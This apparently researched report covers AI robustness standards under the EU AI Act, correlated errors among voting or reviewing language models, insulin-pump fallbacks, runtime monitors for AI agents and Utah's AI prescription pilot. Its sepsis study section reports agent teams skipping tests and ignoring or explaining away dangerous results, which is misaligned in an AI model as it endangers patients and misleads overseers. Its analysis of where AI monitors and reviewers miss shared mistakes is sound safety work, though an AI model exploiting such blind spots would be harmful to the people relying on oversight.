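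There is no harmonised standard on robustness yet. In May 2025, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* project covered accuracy and robustness in a single document, planned as Part 2 of EN 18229. The committee has since separated them. On 4 August 2026, two days after the high-risk duties were originally due to apply, DIN opened one project for accuracy, which it lists as Part 4, and another for robustness, now Part 5.

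Standards on neighbouring subjects are further along. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, lists the quality management standard EN 18286 as published by July. Two CEN-CENELEC drafts went out for comment in May, *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *prEN 18282*, which covers cybersecurity. Publication of the cybersecurity standard is planned for January 2027.

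To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that key standards could skip the final vote if national members approved the draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments on such a draft will be held until the next version. A first edition may therefore contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out.

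International documents fill only part of the gap. CEN and CENELEC have adopted a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, that surveys ways to assess the robustness of neural networks. ISO/IEC is drafting a third part, on statistical methods. Neither these documents nor the planned functional safety specification, TS 22440, would by itself give a supplier the legal presumption.

### No failure rate, levels or required architecture

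Functional safety starts from a hazard and derives a target failure rate for the function that protects against it. The Act also requires suppliers to identify and evaluate risks, but it has no step for deriving a permitted failure rate from them.

| | AI Act | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | An "appropriate" level of robustness | A limit on dangerous failures of each safety function |
| Grades | The same requirements for all high-risk systems | Four SILs |
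| Redundancy | Optional | A minimum that depends on the SIL and the type of equipment |
| Development methods | Mostly left to suppliers and standards | Recommended methods for each SIL |
| Who assesses compliance | The supplier for infrastructure, an outside body for most medical software | An independent assessor |

For infrastructure, the last row may matter as much as the missing numbers, because the company that sells the load-balancing agent decides for itself whether the agent is appropriately robust. A regulator can challenge that decision later.

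The argument for flexibility is that robustness means different things in different systems. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, ask what has to stay stable and against which disturbances. A video filter for children should block harmful videos even if it blocks some acceptable ones, while a shop may accept false alarms to catch most thieves. No single accuracy threshold would suit both. *Lost in Vagueness* also warns that fixed standards are hard to keep current as technology changes.

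Other papers defend a flexible duty on different grounds. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* sets out criteria for matching controls, including robustness, to the risk. A tool that flags worn street lamps would then need less testing than one that disconnects substations. *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* found the draft of Article 15 clear from an engineering point of view and close to what builders of such systems expect.

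Tamponi and colleagues conclude that the Act leaves too much for suppliers to interpret because it provides no measures or thresholds of acceptability. For example, one supplier of an agent that controls gas pressure might run 300 simulated sensor faults without a dangerous mistake, while another runs 30,000. By the zero-failure rule, the first has shown with 95% confidence that its agent mishandles fewer than 1% of such faults, and the second fewer than 0.01%. Both could describe their agents as appropriately robust, and a buyer would have no legal threshold for judging either one.

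The Act covers contexts too varied for a single numerical limit, but it still needs a method for setting limits. IEC 61508 provides a common method for setting different limits for equipment as varied as machine guards and railway signals. The Act could keep its general wording if standards supplied such a method for AI.

Tamponi and colleagues similarly propose that general standards define the shared terms and principles, while standards for each field identify the relevant disturbances and guide the choice of tests. They also propose a public repository of benchmarks and lessons from use, so that the methods could change faster than the standards. With work on the general robustness standard restarting only in August 2026, detailed standards for hospitals or power grids are unlikely to be ready by December 2027. The first suppliers of infrastructure agents to come under Article 15 will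 probably have to set their own failure limits and defend them to regulators.

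## Whether several AI agents can check one another

A hospital that doesn't trust one AI agent with drug orders can have three agents prepare each order and use the answer that at least two give, or have a second agent review the first one's work. If each agent gets one order in 100 wrong and the three make their mistakes independently, a majority is wrong at most about once in 3,400 orders. This calculation doesn't apply if their mistakes aren't independent. Software engineers ran into the same problem in the 1980s, when they had separate teams write the same program in the hope of making it very reliable.

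### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers call this technique, combined with a majority vote, N-version programming. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently.

Students at two American universities, 3,000 miles apart, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs. They counted a version as failing on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a well-tested reference program.

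Six versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. Eight versions failed at once on two inputs. Versions from both universities shared the faults, so a common teacher can't explain them.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one version. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. This mistake made one version fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first version also failed on all 37.

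Algirdas Avižienis, whose definitions of fault, error and failure appear in the first section, had championed N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He and three former students objected that the programs Knight and Leveson studied came from a casual classroom process with too little testing, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. In a stricter UCLA experiment, programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

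Knight and Leveson replied about five years later, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that their versions had failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, far less often than the versions in those UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because programs with quite different faults can fail on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA group had tested for independence statistically. A NASA-led team had done so with 20 programs from four universities, and it also rejected independence. That team included John Kelly, one of the critics. Another critic, Michael Lyu, later wrote *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* with Cai and Vouk. That study presents new data and still describes the correlation of faults as a matter of debate.

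The reply seems to me to win on the narrow question, but one objection deserves more credit than it got.

 

Mark Joseph argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if several versions of the program make the same mistake, because versions that make different mistakes can't form a majority. Knight and Leveson also counted failure to reach a majority as a system failure, because the technique is supposed to keep the service running. Which view is right depends on whether the system has a safe state to fall back on. Swedish State Railways ran two programs side by side in the Gothenburg area and turned the signals red whenever they disagreed, so only shared mistakes were dangerous. A ventilator has no such safe state, so failure to reach a majority is dangerous too.

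### Why separate work produces shared failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, supplied the mathematics. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input x. Two versions by programmers who never meet both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

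If two agents failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be the square of the mean failure probability. Uneven difficulty adds the variance of the failure probability across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose each version has a 10% chance of failing on the same 10% of inputs and never fails on the rest. Two versions then fail together on 10% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 1,000. That is ten times the rate of one in 10,000 expected if each had an independent 1% chance of failing on every input. A majority of three versions is wrong on about one input in 360, compared with one in 3,400 under independence, but this is still better than a single version, which fails on one in 100.

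Voting can also increase errors. Suppose nine agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each gets it wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is then wrong only about 0.09% of the time. If each agent is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 73% of the time. Voting therefore reduces random errors, including much of the inconsistency between an agent's repeated runs, but it makes a mistake more likely when most of the agents tend to make it.

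### The same mistakes in language models

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The study combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests.

| | Students, 1986 | AI coding agents, 2026 |
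|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Average failures per million inputs, one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per million inputs, three voting | about 40 | 131 |

The agents wrote better programs than the students, but voting improved their results only threefold, compared with nearly eighteenfold for the students. The totals are consistent with a mistake shared by many of the agents' programs. If 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, every trio with at least two of those programs would fail on all 419, and the average over all trios would be 131 failures. Voting removed the failures of one very bad program, which had failed 10,469 times, but did not correct the shared mistake.

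That mistake was geometric. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the supplier often didn't help, since 87 of 158 pairs of failing programs from different agent systems failed on exactly the same inputs. But none of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so anyone who had known to choose one of those would not have needed a vote.

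Language models also tend to make the same mistakes when answering questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more, but accurate models made similar mistakes even when their makers and designs differed. Wrong answer keys could account for some of this agreement, because two models that both gave the true answer would count as sharing an error.

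*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result, using a measure of agreement that subtracts the amount expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. Across 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes. If that continues, better agents will fail less often but will be less useful for checking one another.

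Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted correlation into a number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, that number is

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8%, whereas independent judges would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the one most of 100 people gave, and Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about, so models might do better at checking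 doses when the answers are clear.

Pairwise correlations can still understate the risk that every model in a large panel fails on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, whereas a statistical model fitted to the correlation of every pair predicted 2.3%. Choosing among the models' answers, by vote or any other method, could therefore get at most 94.8% of the problems right. Chen also found that, among models of similar quality, a mixed group whose errors overlapped less did better than repeated answers from a single model.

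### One model reviewing another

An AI agent checking another agent's work can catch only the mistakes it wouldn't make itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key, and the judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than they were, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given too.

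Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the overlap as a formula. If two models accept false statements with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both accept the same false statement with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose an agent and its reviewer each accept 10% of false statements. If their errors were independent, the reviewer would miss 10% of the agent's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.36, which Gorbett and colleagues measured for models of the same family, it would miss 42%. A reviewer from a different family, at their measured correlation of 0.26, would miss 33%. A reviewer from the same family with half the error rate would miss 29%, so in this example halving the reviewer's error rate catches slightly more mistakes than switching to a different family.

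Pairing models from different families had an even smaller measured benefit. In tests of 15 open-weight models, pairs from the same family accepted the same false statement 9.8% of the time, and pairs from different families did so 8.9% of the time. Another method of reading the models' judgments from their internal activity gave the opposite result, with 8.4% for pairs from the same family and 8.9% for pairs from different families.

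### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A team can also miss a problem that any one of its members would have caught alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

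The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000, but it could not do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so a program within budget could treat only 14 of the 100 test patients, while 28 had sepsis. The agents therefore had to choose which goal to favour.

Teams prioritised cost far more than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models. But the gap did not always grow with capability. When the task was to build a news recommender without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

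Transcripts of the sepsis runs suggest why. Agents in teams tested the finished program on real data less often, so they found fewer of the dangerous results it produced. When they did find one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Differences in testing the program, finding dangerous results and fixing them statistically accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap, but they explained the recommender results much less well.

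Adding reviewers did not reliably help, whether the programmers reviewed one another, each had a separate reviewer or the manager reviewed everything. Telling reviewers to look for safety problems made no reliable difference either. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work, and one programmer became safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any file. Having a lead restored testing and repair. The specification alone helped modestly, apparently by making each programmer more cautious.

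Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models and used another Claude model to classify the transcripts. They judged the team against a single agent, whose behaviour may not be safe enough for a hospital. A safety lead that runs on the same model as the team shares its blind spots. It can find a failure that nobody looked for, but it will probably miss one that the model doesn't recognise as a failure.

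### What a standard would ask for

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes several supposedly separate parts fail. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration disabled all three parts of a triply redundant system. They note that hardware designers search for such causes and change the design to remove them or make them rarer, because they don't trust duplication by itself. A standard for AI agents would require the same search before a supplier could claim any credit for a second or third agent.

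| Shared cause | Effect on three voting agents | Possible countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| An old blood result in the patient's record | All three calculate the same wrong dose | A program that rejects results past a set age |
| An ambiguous instruction | All three read it the same wrong way | A separately written specification for the check |
| Similar training | All three overlook the same drug interaction | A lookup in a maintained interaction table |
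| One cloud service | All three stop at once | A local backup that needs no network |

The search can't stop at one site if, for example, many utilities rely on the same model.

The supplier would then have to estimate how often the agents fail together by running them on the same cases, including some with injected faults, and counting the joint failures. By the zero-failure rule, 3,000 representative cases without a joint failure support an upper limit of one in 1,000 on the joint failure rate. Butler and Finelli showed that no experiment can establish independence at the very low failure rates required of aircraft, but many agents have less strict targets.

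Some of the mistakes that models share can be counted without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite statements, such as "x is greater than y" and "x is less than y", chosen so that exactly one was true. If two models each accept both statements, they have made the same mistake. This count is a minimum, because it misses cases where both models accept only the false statement.

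The estimate determines how much protection a reviewer may be credited with. If an agent makes a dangerous mistake in one order in 100 and the reviewer misses 40% of those mistakes, one order in 250 still goes through with a dangerous mistake. The reviewer reduces the risk by a factor of 2.5, although its own 10% error rate might suggest a factor of ten.

A checker that uses a different method adds more than a second vendor's model if different cases are hard for it. In Eckhardt and Lee's equation, the covariance between the two methods' difficulties then replaces the variance, and it can be zero or negative. For example, a rule that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum is no less reliable when a doctor's note is confusing. Simple safeguards of this kind have a long record outside AI. But none of these studies compared one directly with a second vendor's model, and a rule catches only the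 hazards it was written to catch. Adding kidney function to the maximum-dose rule won't help if the rule uses the same outdated blood result as the agent.

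## How automated insulin delivery stays safe when its controller fails

Automated insulin delivery systems already rely on fixed dose limits, which are easier to verify than a second AI model. They treat people with type 1 diabetes, who make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too much insulin causes low glucose (hypoglycaemia), which can lead to seizures, unconsciousness and death. Too little can cause ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood that can also kill. The systems change the dose every few minutes without anyone approving each change. They perform a far narrower task than an AI agent, but they show how engineers let software dose a patient even though its inputs and equipment can fail.

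### Sensor, algorithm and pump

Tandem Diabetes Care's *t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Control-IQ Technology User Guide* (2022) describes one such system. A sensor under the skin sends glucose readings to a pump, and software called Control-IQ uses them to adjust the basal rate, the steady trickle of insulin the body needs between meals. Every five minutes, Control-IQ predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. It aims to keep glucose between 112.5 and 160 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and can add an extra dose, or correction bolus, up to once an hour if it predicts more than 180. ADCES (2026), the US professional association for diabetes educators, compares these settings with those of four other systems. The wearer still enters the carbohydrates in each meal.

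### Lost sensor signal

A lost signal is the easiest fault to detect, because the readings stop. Control-IQ keeps adjusting insulin for the first 20 minutes, so a brief dropout changes little. After that, the pump delivers the basal rates that the wearer and a clinician programmed, up to 3 units an hour. It vibrates or beeps every five minutes until the signal returns, and automation then resumes.

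The preset rate keeps the wearer supplied with insulin, but it doesn't adjust to changing conditions. If glucose falls during exercise, the pump no longer cuts the dose and can't warn of the fall. The cap also means that someone who needs more than 3 units an hour has to turn Control-IQ off to get it.

The five systems that ADCES compares have different fallbacks:

| System | After sensor data stop | If the data don't return |
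|---|---|---|
| Tandem t:slim X2 and Mobi | Preset basal rates after 20 minutes | Preset rates continue |
| Omnipod 5 | A basal rate that ignores glucose, after 20 minutes | The same mode continues |
| twiist | Preset basal rates within 30 minutes | Preset rates continue |
| MiniMed 780G | A basal rate that ignores glucose | Preset rates, unless the wearer enters a finger-prick reading in time |
| iLet | Automatic dosing from finger-prick readings that the wearer enters | Insulin delivery stops after 72 hours |

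The iLet differs in having no preset basal rate to return to, because it starts from the wearer's weight and learns the rest. Not having to program rates makes it simpler to use, but ADCES calls a backup insulin plan vital if the sensor is out for more than 72 hours.

### Wrong sensor reading

A wrong reading is more dangerous than a missing one because the loop keeps running on it. Hydroxyurea, a drug for cancer and sickle cell disease, makes Dexcom glucose sensors read too high. Tandem Diabetes Care's page of current warnings, *t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Control-IQ+ Technology*, says that people who rely on these readings could take too much insulin and miss alerts for low glucose.

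If the sensor reads 60 mg/dL too high and the software holds the reading at 120, the true value is 60, which is already low. Control-IQ warns when it predicts a reading below 70 within 15 minutes, but with this sensor, a reading below 70 corresponds to a true value below 10. The alert can't compensate for the controller's mistake because both use the same sensor.

Some devices check for signs of a bad sensor. The MiniMed 780G, for example, can switch to its fallback rate if it detects that the sensor may be inaccurate. Otherwise, the wearer has to catch the error by noticing symptoms and doing a finger-prick test, which measures glucose independently. Tandem Diabetes Care tells users who take hydroxyurea not to base treatment decisions on Dexcom readings, but this works only if they read the warning and remember it.

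A limit on total insulin is a last defence. Control-IQ suspends delivery for at least five minutes if it calculates, for 20 minutes in a row, that the wearer has received half a typical day's insulin within two hours. For someone who uses 40 units a day, the limit is 20 units. If each unit lowers glucose by 45 mg/dL, 20 units that the wearer didn't need could in theory lower it by 900 mg/dL, so the limit could still allow a fatal overdose. But a much lower limit would interrupt the insulin that people need for large meals.

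### Blocked tubing

Insulin can also fail to reach the body because the tubing is blocked or leaking, or because the cannula, the small tube under the skin, has come out. Pumps can detect some blockages. The twiist, for instance, has a "line block" alarm. After this alarm, the wearer should replace the infusion set (the tubing and cannula) unless the tubing has just come loose.

A leak is harder to detect because the pump still pushes out the right amount. When glucose rises, the software increases insulin delivery, but the extra insulin leaks out too. Control-IQ alerts the wearer to check the cartridge, tubing and infusion site if it has already increased insulin, the glucose reading is above 200 mg/dL and it predicts no fall in the next 30 minutes. The software may also count the leaked insulin as active in the body and recommend too small a correction dose.

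Software cannot restore insulin delivery when the tube fails, so the fallback is a syringe or an insulin pen. Tandem Diabetes Care tells users to carry one because the pump holds only rapid-acting insulin, and the body therefore has no long-acting reserve if delivery stops. If glucose stays high without explanation, for example above 300 mg/dL for more than two hours, ADCES advises wearers to test for ketones, the acids that cause ketoacidosis, and replace the infusion set.

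Blocked or leaking lines are a danger in practice. In two trials, 190 people used Control-IQ for between four and six months. None had severe hypoglycaemia, but one developed ketoacidosis after an infusion site failed. That adds up to between 63 and 95 years of use, or roughly 550,000 to 830,000 hours. As a rough comparison, this is enough under the zero-failure rule to support a SIL 1 rate for severe hypoglycaemia, but not SIL 2. The trials can't show how the system performs in people unlike the participants, such as those who take hydroxyurea.

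### The rules for closed-loop devices

IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment, requires equipment to remain acceptably safe in a single fault condition, when one protective measure has failed or one abnormal condition is present. Designers can use a protective measure with a negligible probability of failure, or add a second measure. If they add a second, either the first fault must be detected before the second measure fails, or the second must have a negligible probability of failure. Faults that go undetected are therefore a bigger problem than faults that trigger an alarm. A wearer whose pump beeps about a lost signal can fix the problem the same evening, while a biased sensor may go unnoticed until something else fails too.

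A companion standard, IEC 60601-1-10, covers closed-loop controllers, which adjust a treatment according to the body's measured response. Its scope included adaptive controllers and neural networks (IEC, 2007). Medical engineers thus had a standard for learned controllers while IEC 61508, in Lundteigen's reading, still excluded AI from safety functions.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends this companion standard to manufacturers. The agency's non-binding guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), uses the standard's term "fallback mode" for the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops normal operation. Under the guidance, manufacturers should consider each fault individually as well as possible interactions between faults. If the fallback depends on a person, they should consider how long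 that person needs to react, and the device must not get in the way of someone taking over. For controllers that use machine learning, the FDA asks for a description of the model, its training and the patients the data came from, and advises manufacturers to discuss their test plans with the agency.

The guidance also describes a hazard that can arise even when nothing has broken. A controller may keep a patient's blood pressure steady by giving more and more of a drug. The pressure alarm stays silent, so staff may not realise that the patient is getting worse. FDA therefore wants the device to show past and current doses as well as the blood pressure reading. An agent that keeps rearranging staff to cover a growing shortage creates the same problem, so its operator needs to see how much it is compensating.

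FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets binding US requirements for insulin software. The agency created this device category in December 2019, when it authorised Control-IQ, and still used it in December 2025 to clear a version of the Omnipod 5 algorithm (FDA, 2025). The software may normally take glucose data only from sensors cleared for this purpose, and may command only suitable cleared pumps. It must stay safe when data fall outside specified bounds. It must also record its commands, the pump's confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

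Treatment must also stay safe when communication fails and when it resumes. If software orders two units of insulin just as the connection drops, it may get no confirmation that the pump received the order. Sending the order again after reconnecting could double the dose. AI agents have the same problem when a pharmacy system times out. One solution is to give each order a unique number and have the pharmacy system ignore duplicates.

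None of these requirements sets a maximum failure rate. FDA decides what is "appropriate", much as suppliers do under the EU AI Act, but FDA reviews the evidence before the product goes on sale. The bounds on data also don't catch wrong readings that fall within them, such as 180 when the true value is 90. According to MobiHealthNews, FDA acknowledged when it authorised Control-IQ that the software could still miscalculate a dose or deliver insulin late.

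### The Simplex architecture

In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, a general design for using a complex controller that nobody can fully verify. The complex controller normally runs the equipment, while a simple monitor checks whether the equipment is approaching a dangerous condition. If it is, the monitor switches control to a simple backup controller. Only the monitor, the backup and the switch between them need rigorous verification. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which had sophisticated new flight-control software and a second controller based on the older 747's. Engineers now often call this approach runtime assurance.

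The monitor has to act while the backup can still prevent harm. Suppose the water in a tank can rise by at most 2 cm a second. The monitor checks the level once a second, and the backup takes nine seconds to close the inlet valve. The water can rise 20 cm in that time, so the monitor must switch when the level is still at least 20 cm below the rim:

margin = fastest rise × (time between checks + time to take over)

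Insulin makes the boundary harder to set because the boundary has to account for insulin already in the body, which keeps working for hours after the pump stops. If a person's glucose is 150 mg/dL and each unit lowers it by 50, 1.6 units of active insulin are enough to bring it down to 70. A monitor that used only the current reading could allow three more units and stop the pump too late.

Commercial insulin systems use only parts of this design. The preset basal rate is a simple backup controller, but missing data usually triggers it, rather than a prediction that glucose will cross a boundary.

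Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) apply the same idea to AI in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. In what they call the trustworthiness perspective, engineers try to make the AI itself reliable through training, testing and internal safeguards. In the dependability perspective, engineers trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler guard systems that they can verify. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability perspective because nobody understands the inner workings of learned models well enough to show that the models contain few faults, and testing alone can't make up for that. They accept that most real designs will need some of both.

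Their clearest success case is an unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a fixed area. An AI can fly it freely because conventional navigation equipment can detect when the aircraft nears the edge and conventional guidance can turn it back. A self-driving car is much harder to protect because its guard must locate pedestrians, which usually requires machine learning.

### What a monitor is worth

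Suppose an agent takes a bad action one time in 100 and a monitor catches 99% of them. If the two fail independently, the share of actions that are bad and get through is

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

At 100 actions a day, that is one every 100 days instead of one a day. This design is attractive because the monitor needs to be only moderately good.

But the agent and its monitor may fail together, for example because both read the same outdated record. If the monitor misses half of the agent's bad actions for this reason, one action in 200 is still bad and goes uncaught. This is why Bloomfield and Rushby call it simplistic to multiply the two failure rates.

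They see a way around this if the monitor is simple enough that it may contain no faults at all. Suppose engineers are 99% sure it is fault-free. If they are right, it stops every bad action it was designed to stop. If they are wrong, at worst it stops none, and one action in 100 is bad. The average is again one in 10,000, but this calculation doesn't assume that the agent and the monitor fail on different cases. There is still a 1% chance that the monitor is flawed, and every hospital that uses it would then have the same flaw.

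This calculation covers only the bad actions that the monitor's rules describe. If a fifth of the agent's bad actions break no rule, a monitor that catches 99% of the others lets through about one bad action in every 480 actions. Even a monitor that caught all of the others would let through one in 500. Once a monitor catches nearly every rule violation, further progress requires better rules or a better agent.

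Real monitors of language-model agents can fall far short of 99%. Kaynar and colleagues tried a supervising model and code check, which cut wrong answers stated as fact by only 38%. The comparison is harsh because those checks had to judge free-form answers, which is much harder than enforcing a fixed dose limit.

### The cost of false alarms

A monitor also blocks some correct actions. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and 1% are wrong, a monitor that catches 99% of the wrong actions and blocks 2% of the correct ones raises 99 real alarms and 198 false ones, so two alarms in three are false. If a better agent gets only 0.1% of its actions wrong, the same monitor raises about ten real alarms and 200 false ones. Staff who find that 20 alarms in 21 are false will probably stop checking them carefully.

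Blocking a good action can do harm as well. Let p be the share of the agent's actions that are bad, c the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the share of good actions that it blocks. If a bad action does harm H on average and a wrongly blocked one does harm h, the monitor prevents more harm than it causes only if

p × c × H > (1 − p) × f × h

The monitor is worthwhile for the first agent if a wrongly blocked order does less than half as much harm as a bad one, and for the better agent if it does less than about a twentieth as much. A delayed cholesterol tablet easily meets the stricter limit, but a delayed antibiotic for a patient with sepsis may not, so the same monitor could help on one ward and do harm on another.

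Some designs reduce unnecessary interventions. Bloomfield and Rushby describe three layers in nuclear power plants: an ordinary control system that runs the plant, a limitation system that makes gentler corrections when conditions drift, and a shutdown system that acts as the last resort. The limitation system makes disruptive shutdowns rarer, but the safety case relies on the shutdown system. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest separate guards for separate situations. A hospital could, for example, set one morphine limit for patients who have never taken opioids and a higher one for patients in long-term palliative care, but it would need a reliable way to tell which limit applies.

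The complex controller also has to account for the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a car's main software might choose a manoeuvre that is safe but close enough to the limit to trigger emergency braking. Similarly, a prescribing agent should be given the dose limits and stay within them. A separate system should still enforce those limits, so that the agent's mistakes can't change them.

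### What carries over to AI agents

Dose limits apply most directly to AI agents. A program that blocks any dose above a maximum does so regardless of the agent's reasons, so a persuasive explanation has no effect. But if the maximum depends on the patient's weight and the program reads a weight in pounds as kilograms, it will allow more than double the intended maximum.

Permission checks work the same way. Insulin software may send commands only to suitable pumps, and an agent's account could let it order blood tests but not opioids. A similar rule for inputs would have the agent accept laboratory results only from the hospital's own system and only with a recent timestamp. Restricting sensors works for insulin software because a glucose reading is a single number from a known device. An agent that also reads letters and patients' messages can't get all its information from approved instruments,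 so the rule would cover only part of its input.

Delaying an action gives someone time to cancel it if it's a mistake. Tandem Diabetes Care gives users ten seconds to cancel a bolus before any insulin flows. A hospital could hold an agent's non-urgent orders for an hour, so that they could be cancelled if a pharmacist objected or an updated test result ruled them out. The delay doesn't help if nobody notices the mistake, and urgent orders can't wait.

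Conventional software can also check some of an agent's more complicated work. Bloomfield and Rushby note that it doesn't matter how an AI produced a plan, schedule or piece of code if a verified tool can show that the result is acceptable. For instance, a program could easily check that an agent's rota leaves every intensive-care shift with enough nurses, even though a good rota may be hard to find.

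No simple boundary of this kind would catch a wrong but plausible diagnosis. Suppose an agent mistakes a patient's heart attack for heartburn and prescribes an antacid. The dose is normal, the agent is allowed to prescribe it, and a doctor could cancel it at any time. The patient is harmed because the heart attack goes untreated. To catch the mistake, a monitor would have to diagnose the patient, which is the same hard problem the agent failed to solve.

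Bloomfield and Rushby describe a comparable failure in a 2018 crash in Arizona, where an Uber self-driving car killed a woman walking with her bicycle. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, "other" and bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. A monitor that checked the car's plans against the same unreliable classifications and predictions would have been unlikely to trigger braking.

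Simple rules can still catch some known diagnostic errors. A hospital could require a recent heart tracing before it lets an agent treat chest pain as heartburn. A program can check this without judging the diagnosis, but only if someone has recorded the chest pain in a form the program can read. Each rule covers one error, which the hospital would have to anticipate.

An insulin pump can fall back to a basal rate that a clinician chose for that patient, which is reasonably safe for some hours. A patient without a diagnosis has no such default treatment. If a patient may have sepsis, giving antibiotics and withholding them both carry risks, and the right choice depends on the facts in doubt. The agent can hand the case to a doctor, but this is safe only if the doctor can review it before the delay does harm.

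## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Renewing a prescription is easier than making a diagnosis, because a clinician has already identified the illness and chosen the drug. In January 2026, Utah became the first US state to let an AI chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*). The company Doctronic runs the chatbot under an agreement that temporarily exempts it from some state licensing rules. But seven months after the launch, doctors were still approving every renewal before it went to a pharmacy (Fierce Healthcare, *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). The state has to decide when the evidence is good enough to remove that check.

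### What the agreement allows

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, lists 192 drugs, including antidepressants, contraceptives, blood thinners and tablets for high blood pressure. Doctronic's system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances, such as opioids. The agreement runs for 12 months, and Doctronic may request one extension of up to 12 more months.

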